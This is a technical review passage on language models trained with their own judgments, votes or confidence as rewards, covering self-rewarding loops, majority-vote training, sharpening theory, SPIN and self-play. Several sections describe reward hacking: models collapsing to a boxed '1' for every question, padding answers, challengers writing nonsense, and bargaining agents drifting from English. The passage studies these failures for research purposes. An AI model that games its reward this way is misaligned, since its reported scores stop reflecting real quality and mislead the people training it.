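Smaller models have a more basic difficulty, because their grades carry little information to begin with. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran the loop on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. When the model graded with a rubric prompt, performance fell from the first self-judged round. They therefore replaced the rubric with a score read directly from the model's probabilities:

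$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y|x)-\log\pi_0(y|x).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before any training and $\pi_t$ is the current one, so an answer scores well if training has already made it more likely. The formula comes from taking the optimal policy under DPO and solving for the reward. The model still judges its own answers, but without a written rubric, so what it has learned so far determines what it is trained to prefer next.

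Accuracy also fell in this loop. The Llama 3 model averaged 80.2% on five tests with answer keys before self-judged training and 81.0% after one round, but 68.6% after five. The Llama 2 model fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the judge having to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good. DPO then trains on that nearly random choice as if it were a clear preference.

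CREAM estimates how far to trust the labels by ranking the same answers with the current model and with the previous round's model. If the two models put 8 of 10 pairs of answers in the same order, the consistency $C$ is 0.8. The training loss then mixes the normal DPO loss with the loss for the reversed pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{best}\succ\text{worst})+(1-C)\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{worst}\succ\text{best}).$$

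Let $P$ be the probability that the model, treated as a judge, assigns to the best answer beating the worst. The loss is $-[C\log P+(1-C)\log(1-P)]$, which is minimized at $P=C$. With a hard label, $C=1$, and DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart without limit. With $C=0.8$, it stops when $P$ reaches 0.8. Bai and colleagues' clamp served the same purpose in 2022.

With CREAM, the Llama 3 model peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still at 82.7% after five. The Llama 2 model reached 50.5%, barely above where it started. An outside reward model that also had access to the tests' labels took the same Llama 2 model to 59.4%, so the self-judge still limited the weaker model. The algorithm averages consistency over all prompts and applies one value of $C$ to every pair, which makes the whole round more cautious without singling out the doubtful pairs. Consistent judgments can also be wrong,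 since two successive models can share a mistake. Even with CREAM, the judge ranked at most 70% of test pairs correctly.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two ways for a model to judge its own answers, the rubric prompt and the probability-based score that CREAM uses. On Mistral-7B, an openly available model, the two methods disagreed about which answer was better on roughly half of the pairs in all three rounds, about the rate expected by chance. Their training method adds a loss that pulls the two judgments' probabilities together whenever at least one is more than 70% confident, and trains only on the pairs where they agree.

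On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, Zhou and colleagues found that the judges were more accurate where they agreed than either was alone, even without the repair. With the repair, the length-controlled win rate of the instruction-tuned Mistral model rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds.

### When the best and worst answers converge

As a model improves, its worst answer to a prompt gets closer to its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B by having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the training pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. The update from each DPO pair has the form

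$$\beta\,\big(1-P\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big),$$

where $P$ is again the probability the model gives to the chosen answer winning. If the two answers are nearly the same inside the network, the two gradients nearly cancel and the model stops learning.

The proof bounds the size of the bracket by the distance between the answers' internal representations, multiplied by a constant that can differ from pair to pair. The theorem therefore does not establish that learning stops in practice. The ordinary loop was still improving on AlpacaEval in its fourth round, though more slowly than at first. Its length-controlled win rates were 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%.

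The fix widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers by changing both. The model from before the first round also answers every prompt, and the lowest-scored answer from either model becomes the rejected one. A trial DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes more answers. If one of them scores higher than the current best, it becomes the chosen one. The real update then starts again from the current model. Two rounds of this method reached 27.9% and took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Four rounds with the old model's answers but no future model reached 25.7%.

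Despite its name, the first half of the repair, which the paper calls "anchored rejection", does not use the old answers to hold the model near its start. Whenever the old model supplies the rejected answer, training pushes the new model away from the old one. The shrinking gap between the model's best and worst answers could also be seen as a natural place to stop. If a judge can no longer tell them apart, the model has little left to learn from its judgments on that prompt, and adding older, weaker answers mostly repeats what the model has already learned.

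As a model's answers converge, CREAM relies less on near-ties, while Temporal Self-Rewarding uses answers that are further apart. If near-identical pairs produce almost no gradient, as Wang, Wang and colleagues argue, noisy labels on those pairs should do little harm. That is hard to reconcile with the steep declines in the CREAM experiments. The two groups used different judges and tests, so each may be right about its own training loop.

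### Self-grading in a released model

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used self-grading to train Kimi K2, a large model it released with open weights in 2025. According to the company's technical report, the model compares its own answers in pairs, using several rubrics. Some describe the general qualities Moonshot wants, some are ones its staff wrote for particular kinds of request, and some are meant to prevent reward hacking. The last group includes rules against opening an answer with praise and against explaining why the answer is good.

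Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to judge answers from existing preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it kept training as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers, so some of what it learned about quality came from checks it could not influence. Those checks constrain its other judgments only indirectly, because knowing which proof is correct does not make a model a good judge of a condolence letter. Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even where the question is ambiguous.

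### Whether the judge gets better

Yuan and colleagues hoped for "a kind of virtuous circle", in which a better model becomes a better judge, which then trains a still better model. They tested this idea on the held-out Open Assistant rankings, and the Meta-Rewarding experiments later used rankings from the same collection. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge's order matched the human order. The 70B and 8B figures come from slightly different measures, so only changes within a column are comparable.

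| Stage | Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding with length control | Llama 3 8B, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grading examples | 65.1% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After grading examples | 78.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 80.4% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 81.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | not run | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | not run | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The 70B judge improved by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the grading examples filtered by human rankings, and only 3 came from the two rounds of self-training. Even if all 541 test examples counted as independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so a 3-point gain in a single run is weak evidence. The 8B judge ended about where it began, with or without the meta-judge. It peaked in round 2 at about two standard errors above its starting point, then lost most of that gain in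 the next round. The Meta-Rewarding paper suggests that the judge had adapted to machine-written answers and so became less suited to human-written ones.

That explanation points to a weakness in the test, because Open Assistant's rankings cover replies that people wrote, whereas a self-judge grades its own model's replies. The Meta-Rewarding experiments also measured the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on answers from the original Llama model. On 170 fixed pairs, agreement was 56.0% before any training and 57.4% after four rounds, which is no real change and not far above guessing. When the judge itself picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 55.8% of the time before training and 64.5% after. Part of that rise came from the grading examples, which had already brought agreement to 61.7%. The figures do not show whether the judge became better at spotting the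 best and worst answers or moved towards GPT-4's preferences.

Smaller judges did worse. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the ordinary loop, the Mistral-7B rubric judge was right on about half of the RewardBench pairs, and the instruction-tuned version on about 60%, even with ties excluded.

In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, the ordinary loop with length control raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 10 points, even though its judge's agreement with people fell slightly. A model can improve without its judge improving, because a judge that is right 63% of the time still picks better answers more often than worse ones, and some of its errors cancel over thousands of prompts. The feedback between better judging and better answers may therefore add very little, and most of the gain may come from a fairly constant judge that was already useful at the start.

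AI-judged benchmarks are weak evidence that the answers improved, because the judge used in training and the benchmark's judge can have the same biases. Zhou and colleagues showed this effect for length when they ran the ordinary training loop on the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

| Round | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
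| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 | 49.4% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 | 50.6% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 | 49.8% |

The raw win rate kept rising, but with length taken into account, nearly all of the gain is gone by round 3, and accuracy on the mathematics test did not change. The 20.4% that Yuan and colleagues report on AlpacaEval is a raw win rate, for answers that had more than doubled in length.

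Length is the easiest shared preference to measure, but two language models could also both favor headings, a confident tone or the manner of an AI assistant, which the rubric explicitly rewards. No benchmark in these papers corrects for those preferences. However, the Meta-Rewarding gains remained after controlling for length. Flat scores on mathematics would also be expected if training on everyday requests improved only the answers to everyday requests. Temporal Self-Rewarding brought small gains on tests with answer keys, from 53.0% to 56.3% on GSM8K and from 50.5% to 54.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

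Human readers could settle more of this than another benchmark could, but few have rated the output of models that judge their own answers during training. Yuan and colleagues rated answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the later models by growing margins, in line with GPT-4's judgments, but did not control for length.

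## Rewarding agreement and confidence

Vote rewards and confidence rewards don't require a written rubric or a model capable of applying one, because they use information that a model produces whenever it answers a question. Given many sampled answers to the same question, a vote reward gives credit to those that match the most common one. A confidence reward gives credit to answers whose tokens had a high probability when the model wrote them.

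Agreement among a model's answers is a reasonable guide to correctness when there are many ways to be wrong. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over a dozen different numbers, the right answer wins almost every vote. Training on the winning answers could teach the model to reach them in one attempt, without a vote. A program has to check whether two answers match, so most experiments use mathematics problems.

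### The vote as an answer key

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. In each step the current model writes $n$ solutions to each question in a small batch. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one serves as the label:

$$r(x,y_i)=\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\mathrm{majority}(y_1,\dots,y_n)\big].$$

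The model then gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update, and the next step's votes come from the updated model. Another group published TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) in 2025. It uses the same reward but trains directly on the test questions, without their answers.

Shafayat and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step, it wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 questions, and the update compared each solution's reward with the average of the others. A small penalty, 0.001 times the KL divergence, discouraged movement away from the base model. They trained on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 from past AIME contests, and on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a competition mathematics site. Parallel runs used the true answers. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another contest.

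With the MATH and AIME problems, training on votes matched the best scores from training on true answers, within statistical uncertainty. On all three training sets, its peak test accuracy was roughly double the base model's. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) acknowledge in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that some of this gain may not come from the votes, since Qwen models also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness.

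On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once and can't be explained by repetition. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it was stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME.

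### Why the same answer to everything wins

In the DAPO run, the vote reward and the average KL divergence per token from the base model rose sharply at about the same time as test accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model ended its answers with a boxed 1 whatever the question. In the paper's examples, only a few unrelated tokens, such as the word "espionage", come before the 1.

A question's average reward is the share of samples that match the most common answer, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the samples agree. A model can therefore earn 1 on every question by always answering correctly, by always giving the same wrong answer to a given question, or by answering "1" to everything. Answering "1" to everything requires no mathematics, and it is hard to train away because the update is zero when all 32 samples earn the same reward. If a different answer does turn up, it earns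 0, even if it is right.

The penalty was too weak to prevent this. Suppose the base model answers "1" to some question 1% of the time. A model that always answers "1" is at least $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats from the base model on that question, which at a weight of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 0.005 of a point. If the winning answer previously had 30% of the votes, full agreement raises the reward by 0.7 of a point. The reference model here was the fixed base model, but a fixed reference limits drift only if the penalty is large enough relative to the reward.

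The vote also counts only the final answer, so the reasoning can get worse without lowering the reward, though it doesn't always. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two outputs of Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of vote training on science questions. One correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar and the other correctly derives the top speed of a wheel, but both give 0 as the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports correct steps followed by a boxed 0. In these examples, the models could evidently still solve the problems but had stopped reporting the solutions.

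### Certainty as the reward

Intuitor, another method from 2025, doesn't need to compare answers. Its reward, which it calls self-certainty, is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. At each position, the formula measures how far the model's prediction is from having no preference at all. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 25% each give 0, 70% for one token and 10% for each of the others give 0.43, and 97% and 1% give 2.08.

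*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with majority voting and three other confidence rewards. The researchers, some of whom had also worked on TTRL, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned each method separately.

| Reward | What earns credit | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
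| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |

The last two kinds of failure follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so the probability reward favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its average by padding an answer with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

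He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps. They conclude that tuning can delay collapse but not prevent it. The starting model seems to matter more. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of that Qwen model fine-tuned on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse during the run. That last result suggests that calling eventual collapse "inevitable", as they do, is too strong, or at least that nobody has trained that model for long enough to see it collapse. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing under voting also gained more from training on true answers.

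### Sharpening

A model that learns only from its own outputs receives no new facts, so it is unclear why this training would improve it. In 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues proposed an explanation they call the sharpening mechanism. In their account, a model may already give its best answer more probability than any other single answer but still rarely produce it, because thousands of others share the rest of the probability. Training makes the best answer easy to produce, so the gain is computational.

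Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, restate the definition. The reward is the log-probability that the base model $\pi_0$ gives to a whole answer, and $y^*(x)$ is the answer with the highest reward. A new model $\hat\pi$ is sharpened, for small numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\,|\,x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

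With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, this means the new model gives at least 90% probability to the base model's most likely answer on at least 95% of questions. The definition doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct.

Tomihari and Sato then work out what training on this reward does. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and with $r=\log\pi_0$ that becomes

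$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. Tomihari and Sato show that whether this improves accuracy depends on the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Accuracy rises if more probable answers are more often correct, and falls if they are more often wrong. They also cite a sampling method that draws answers from this sharpened distribution without any training and comes close to the accuracy of reinforcement learning. That supports the sharpening account, since a gain available without training can't come from new knowledge.

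Voting and log-probability rewards can sharpen a model towards different answers, because a vote adds up all the solutions that reach the same answer, while log-probability scores each text separately. Suppose six correct solutions have 10% probability each and one wrong solution has 40%. The right answer wins a vote with 60%. Raising each text's probability to the power 1.5, as a log-probability reward can, lowers the right answer's share to 43%, because such rewards disfavour answers whose probability is spread over several solutions.

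For voting, He and colleagues prove that the model converges to the base model's majority answer. A perfect filter would produce the same distribution if it treated the majority answer as the true one, so the trained model's distance from the base model on that question is again $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is now the base model's probability of giving the majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition, in which the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1 whether or not that answer is right.

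The proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes during training. If that were true, the model would settle on its original majority answer to each question, and single-sample accuracy would level off at the base model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-sample accuracy. The theorem therefore explains why accuracy rises at first and why errors become more confident. The later collapse means that majority answers have changed, which sharpening one question at a time doesn't explain.

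### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most formal defence of these loops. In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of answers and trains on the differences between their rewards in a DPO-style loss. The reward is the current model's log-probability, and the reference model is the previous round's model. Other loops grade with a written rubric instead, but the paper presents its result as an explanation of those too.

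Let $y_T^*$ be the answer that the final model finds most probable. The theorem bounds the chance that the final model gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+D_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad D_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The number $\kappa_0$ measures how undecided the base model is. It is the average of one divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer, so it equals 2 if the favourite always has 50%. Only $D_T$ depends on $\kappa_0$, and $D_T$ shrinks with every round, so the effect of an undecided start fades. The theorem has four main assumptions.

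- The set of models that training can reach includes the exact optimum of the objective.
- In every round and on every question, the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at least $c$, with $c>0$.
- The favourite always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.
- The KL weight $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem does not refer to correct answers, so a model that gives 99% probability to a wrong answer on every question satisfies its condition. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem does not support that description. It shows that the loop can overcome a base model's uncertainty, but not that it can correct the base model's mistakes. The final model's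 preferred answer need not be the one the base model preferred.

The second assumption is also hard to satisfy for long answers. If the most likely token at each of 500 positions has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about $7\times10^{-12}$. With that value as $c$ and 10,000 pairs per round, the bound is far above 1 and rules nothing out. The guarantee is informative only when the model already gives a single complete text a substantial probability.

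To see what repeated rounds do, let $b$ be the strength of the update, which is $1/\beta$ in the formula above. (Fu and colleagues' objective and loss use the symbol $\beta$ in opposite senses, so $b$ avoids the ambiguity.) When the reference is the previous model, each exact update gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\cdot\pi_t^{\,b}=\pi_t^{\,1+b},$$

and after $T$ rounds the base model's probabilities have the exponent $(1+b)^T$. If the reference stays fixed at the base model while the reward still comes from the current model, the update is $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0\,\pi_t^{\,b}$. The exponent then goes from $a$ to $1+ba$ in each round, and for $b<1$ it converges to $1/(1-b)$.

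Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer 60% probability and the right one 40%, where each answer is a single text, and let $b=0.5$. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a trained model. The theorem probably requires a much larger $b$, with which a single exact round would raise the wrong answer's probability to almost 100%.

| Round | Wrong answer, moving reference | Distance from base (nats) | Wrong answer, fixed reference | Distance from base (nats) |
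|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.005 | 65% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.03 | 67% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.09 | 68% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.35 | 69% | 0.02 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.51 | 69% | 0.02 |

With the moving reference, the exponent is about 58 after ten rounds, and the right answer's probability is close to zero. With the fixed reference, the exponent approaches 2, and the wrong answer's probability levels off at 69%. This limit exists only because $b$ is below 1; for $b\ge 1$, the exponent grows without limit even with a fixed reference. If the scorer is also fixed, the probabilities stop changing after one round, with the wrong answer at 65%.

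The distance of 0.51 nats is $\log(1/0.6)$. The useful filter on a question with a pass rate of 0.2 moved the model 1.61 nats, more than three times as far. So a loop that has made a model certain of a wrong answer can leave it closer to the base model than a loop that has taught it to solve a problem it usually failed. On the question where the majority answer was wrong, settling on the right answer would take a move of $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ nats. Settling on the majority answer always moves the model less than settling on any other, so a penalty on distance favours the majority answer even when it is wrong. Giving the same answer to every question can move the model further, because that answer may have had little probability under the base model on most questions. This fits the jump in KL divergence in the DAPO run. Monitoring divergence can reveal that kind of collapse but may not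 reveal growing confidence in ordinary mistakes.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Training a model on its own majority votes can correct answers that the majority initially got wrong. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples per problem from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 MATH problems. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all questions share. In a batch of 64 or more questions, a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from the other questions.

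The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. A hundred equal steps in the same direction end a hundred steps from the start, while a hundred in unrelated directions end only about ten steps away. Updates from correct labels partly share a direction, such as towards more careful working. If the errors in the wrong labels are unrelated, they largely cancel, and a larger batch reduces their effect.

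Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on the same samples, using five models. After correcting for noise, the two pointed in the same direction on every model, with a cosine of 1 within error (0 would mean they were unrelated). Flipping 20% of the true-answer rewards at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping 20% systematically, by a rule based on answer length, reduced the cosine to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule made the update point slightly away from the correct one. The update from Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.90 with the correct one, or 0.97 after controlling for length, which suggests that part of its error comes from a preference about length that applies to every question.

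The equivalence was less complete in actual training. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on either majority-vote labels or true answers and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Voting raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, and true answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose by 2.6 points with voting and by 9.9 with true answers. Most of the gain from voting was therefore sharpening, in which the model learned to give in a single try the answer it already gave most often. But of 66 hard problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, about three times as many as chance resampling would produce.

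He and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale. They trained a model on single problems, and its greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases. But when they trained it on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two came from the few problems that the model had also corrected after training on them directly, so they were not a random sample.

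Shared parameters probably also explain the collapse. A wrong answer specific to one question adds little to the common direction, but answering "1" is the same change on every question. On hard problems, the samples may scatter so widely that a common small number wins with three or four votes of 32. Each such win would push the model in the same direction, so the answer would win more votes on other questions. This would fit the finding that models collapsed sooner on the harder DAPO set than on MATH, but nobody has yet measured whether it happens. Wilson and colleagues' runs stop at 20 steps, long before the peak in Shafayat and colleagues' runs, but errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors should.

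### Delaying or preventing collapse

Shafayat and colleagues got stable training by using only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by the base model's pass rate, which requires true answers, or by the share of samples that agreed with the majority, which does not. After three passes, training had not collapsed, and test accuracy was close to what training on the full set with true answers achieved. The vote reward settled at about 0.9, which left little to learn from and perhaps little pressure to exploit the reward.

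Vote training is also more stable on very small training sets. In He and colleagues' experiments, it stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The final KL divergence from the reference was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These are presumably averages per token, since going from split votes to full agreement requires a larger move per answer. With so few problems, the model soon gives consistent answers to all of them and the updates stop. Training on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority was wrong still improved scores on two contests. TTRL's setting is therefore relatively safe, because the model trains on a small test set.

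*Co-rewarding* uses votes on a rephrased version of each question to supervise answers to the original, and vice versa. Training was more stable than with ordinary voting, even when the rephrased questions were added to the ordinary run's training data. Cross-checking makes the degenerate optimum harder to reach but doesn't remove it, because a model that gives the same answer to every question still matches the votes on the rephrased versions.

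Frozen labels remove the incentive to give every question the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues had the base model vote once on every question, then trained against the stored answers. If "1" is the stored answer to 3% of the questions, a model that always answers "1" earns an average reward of 0.03. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as live voting. Wilson and colleagues, in contrast, found that labels from a frozen base model were nearly as accurate as live votes but moved the model much less in the direction that training on the true answers would. The two studies used different models, and the first measured accuracy over a whole run while the second measured the update at particular points in training. Models may just learn more slowly from frozen labels. These labels also preserve the base model's mistakes, so they can't improve as the model does.

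Early stopping requires some true answers from outside the training loop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping there preserved most of the gain.

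## Self-play in which the model also writes the questions

In the experiments that replaced the answer key with votes and confidence scores, people still wrote most of the questions. In self-play, the model competes with a copy of itself, or one copy writes problems for another. The idea comes from games. *SPADE* (2026) recounts that TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself in 1995. The rules of backgammon determine the winner however strange the play becomes. Language has no such rules, so self-play in language needs another way to judge which questions and answers are good.

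### An early case of language drift

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to bargain in English. Two agents had to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10, and both scored zero if their final versions of the deal did not match. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised against another network, with the final score as the reward.

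When both agents kept learning during practice, their messages moved away from human language. The score depends only on how the items end up divided, so it doesn't reward staying in English. To limit this drift, Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed as the model trained to imitate people, and gave the learning agent one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

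Some drift remained. On human messages from held-out negotiations, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 after practice. Its logarithm, the average loss per token, rose by about 0.07 nats. Lewis and colleagues point out that the rise may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

Practice also helped much more against the training partner than against people. The practised agent beat the frozen model by 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to human workers by 4.3 to 5.0 and reached a deal with them 67% of the time. The imitation model had lost to human workers by 4.7 to 5.8, but had reached a deal 76% of the time. These networks were tiny and had no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Later designs still face the same problem, because two copies of a model can satisfy a reward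 in ways that nobody outside the game would value.

### SPIN: learning to match a dataset's answers

SPIN takes its questions from a dataset instead of having the model write them. In each round, the previous version of the model answers the questions, and training teaches the current version to tell those answers from the dataset's and to prefer the dataset's.

The loss has the same form as DPO, with last round's model $\pi_t$ as the reference. Let $p_d$ be the distribution that the dataset's answers come from, and take any two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. Training pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ appear in proportion to $p_d(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and pairs in which $b$ beats $a$ in proportion to $p_d(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The loss is lowest when the odds that the model gives to $a$ beating $b$ match the ratio of these two frequencies. Solving for the new model gives

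$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_d(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that their objective has a fixed point at $\pi_t = p_d$, where the fraction is 1 for every answer and the model stops changing. Suppose the dataset gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and the model starts at 50% each. With $\beta=2$, exact updates raise the first answer to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds, and it keeps approaching 80% after that. Most of the loops described so far have no target distribution like $p_d$ to converge to.

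Training isn't guaranteed to reach the fixed point. With $\beta$ below one half, exact updates overshoot the target by more each round, though real updates are far from exact. A dataset usually has only one answer per question, so the optimum on the training set is to reproduce those answers word for word. The method also can't make the model's answers better than the dataset's.

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained on 200,000 dialogues. One SPIN update matched DPO with 62,000 new preference pairs, and a second update beat DPO on most of the benchmarks. So the comparison answers already in the dataset could replace a large set of new preference pairs, at least on these tests.

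### Language Self-Play

In Kuba and colleagues' Language Self-Play, a single model both writes the questions and answers them. As the challenger, it gets a prompt that names a type of task and asks for one input that would stress-test another language model. As the solver, it answers that input with no special prompt.

1. The challenger writes $N$ questions, and the solver writes $G$ answers to each.
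2. A reward model gives every answer a score $R(q,a)$. The average score for a question $q$ is $V(q)$.
3. The solver's update compares each answer's score with $V(q)$, as in GRPO.
4. The challenger's reward is $-V(q)$, so it gains when the solver does badly. Its update compares each question with the average of all the questions.
5. Both updates include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and both change the same parameters.

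If the four answers to one question score 4, 2, 3 and 3, the average is 3. If those to another score 1, 0, 2 and 1, the average is 1. The update makes the challenger more likely to write questions like the second and less likely to write questions like the first. Written as a game, with $\pi_{\mathrm{Ch}}$ the challenger and $\pi_{\mathrm{Sol}}$ the solver, this is

$$\min_{\pi_{\mathrm{Ch}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{Sol}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_{\mathrm{Ch}},\;a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{Sol}}}\big[R(q,a)\big].$$

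The challenger can easily earn this reward by writing meaningless strings, which nobody can answer well. The KL penalty discourages this because the starting model would almost never write such strings, but in some runs the play still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver began to answer most queries in Python, whatever the question.

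Kuba and colleagues address this by adding a quality score to the rewards. The frozen starting model reads each question and answer and gives up to seven points, two for a clear, identifiable request and five for the answer. The solver's reward becomes $R+R_Q$, and the challenger's becomes $-V+V_Q$, where $V_Q$ is the question's average quality score. They report that with this change they could continue training more or less indefinitely.

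Both averages in $-V+V_Q$ are taken over the same answers, so the challenger gains most when the frozen model rates an exchange highly and the reward model rates it poorly. The new reward can favor hard but sensible questions this way, but as a side effect it can also favor any question on which the two models apply different standards, whether or not the question is hard.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta. GPT-4o compared each trained model's AlpacaEval answers with those of the untrained model and could declare a tie. The baseline win rate is 33.3%, not 50%, because the untrained model wins, ties and loses equally often when compared with itself.

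| Training | Starting model | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% |
| GRPO on the Alpaca prompts | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.6% |
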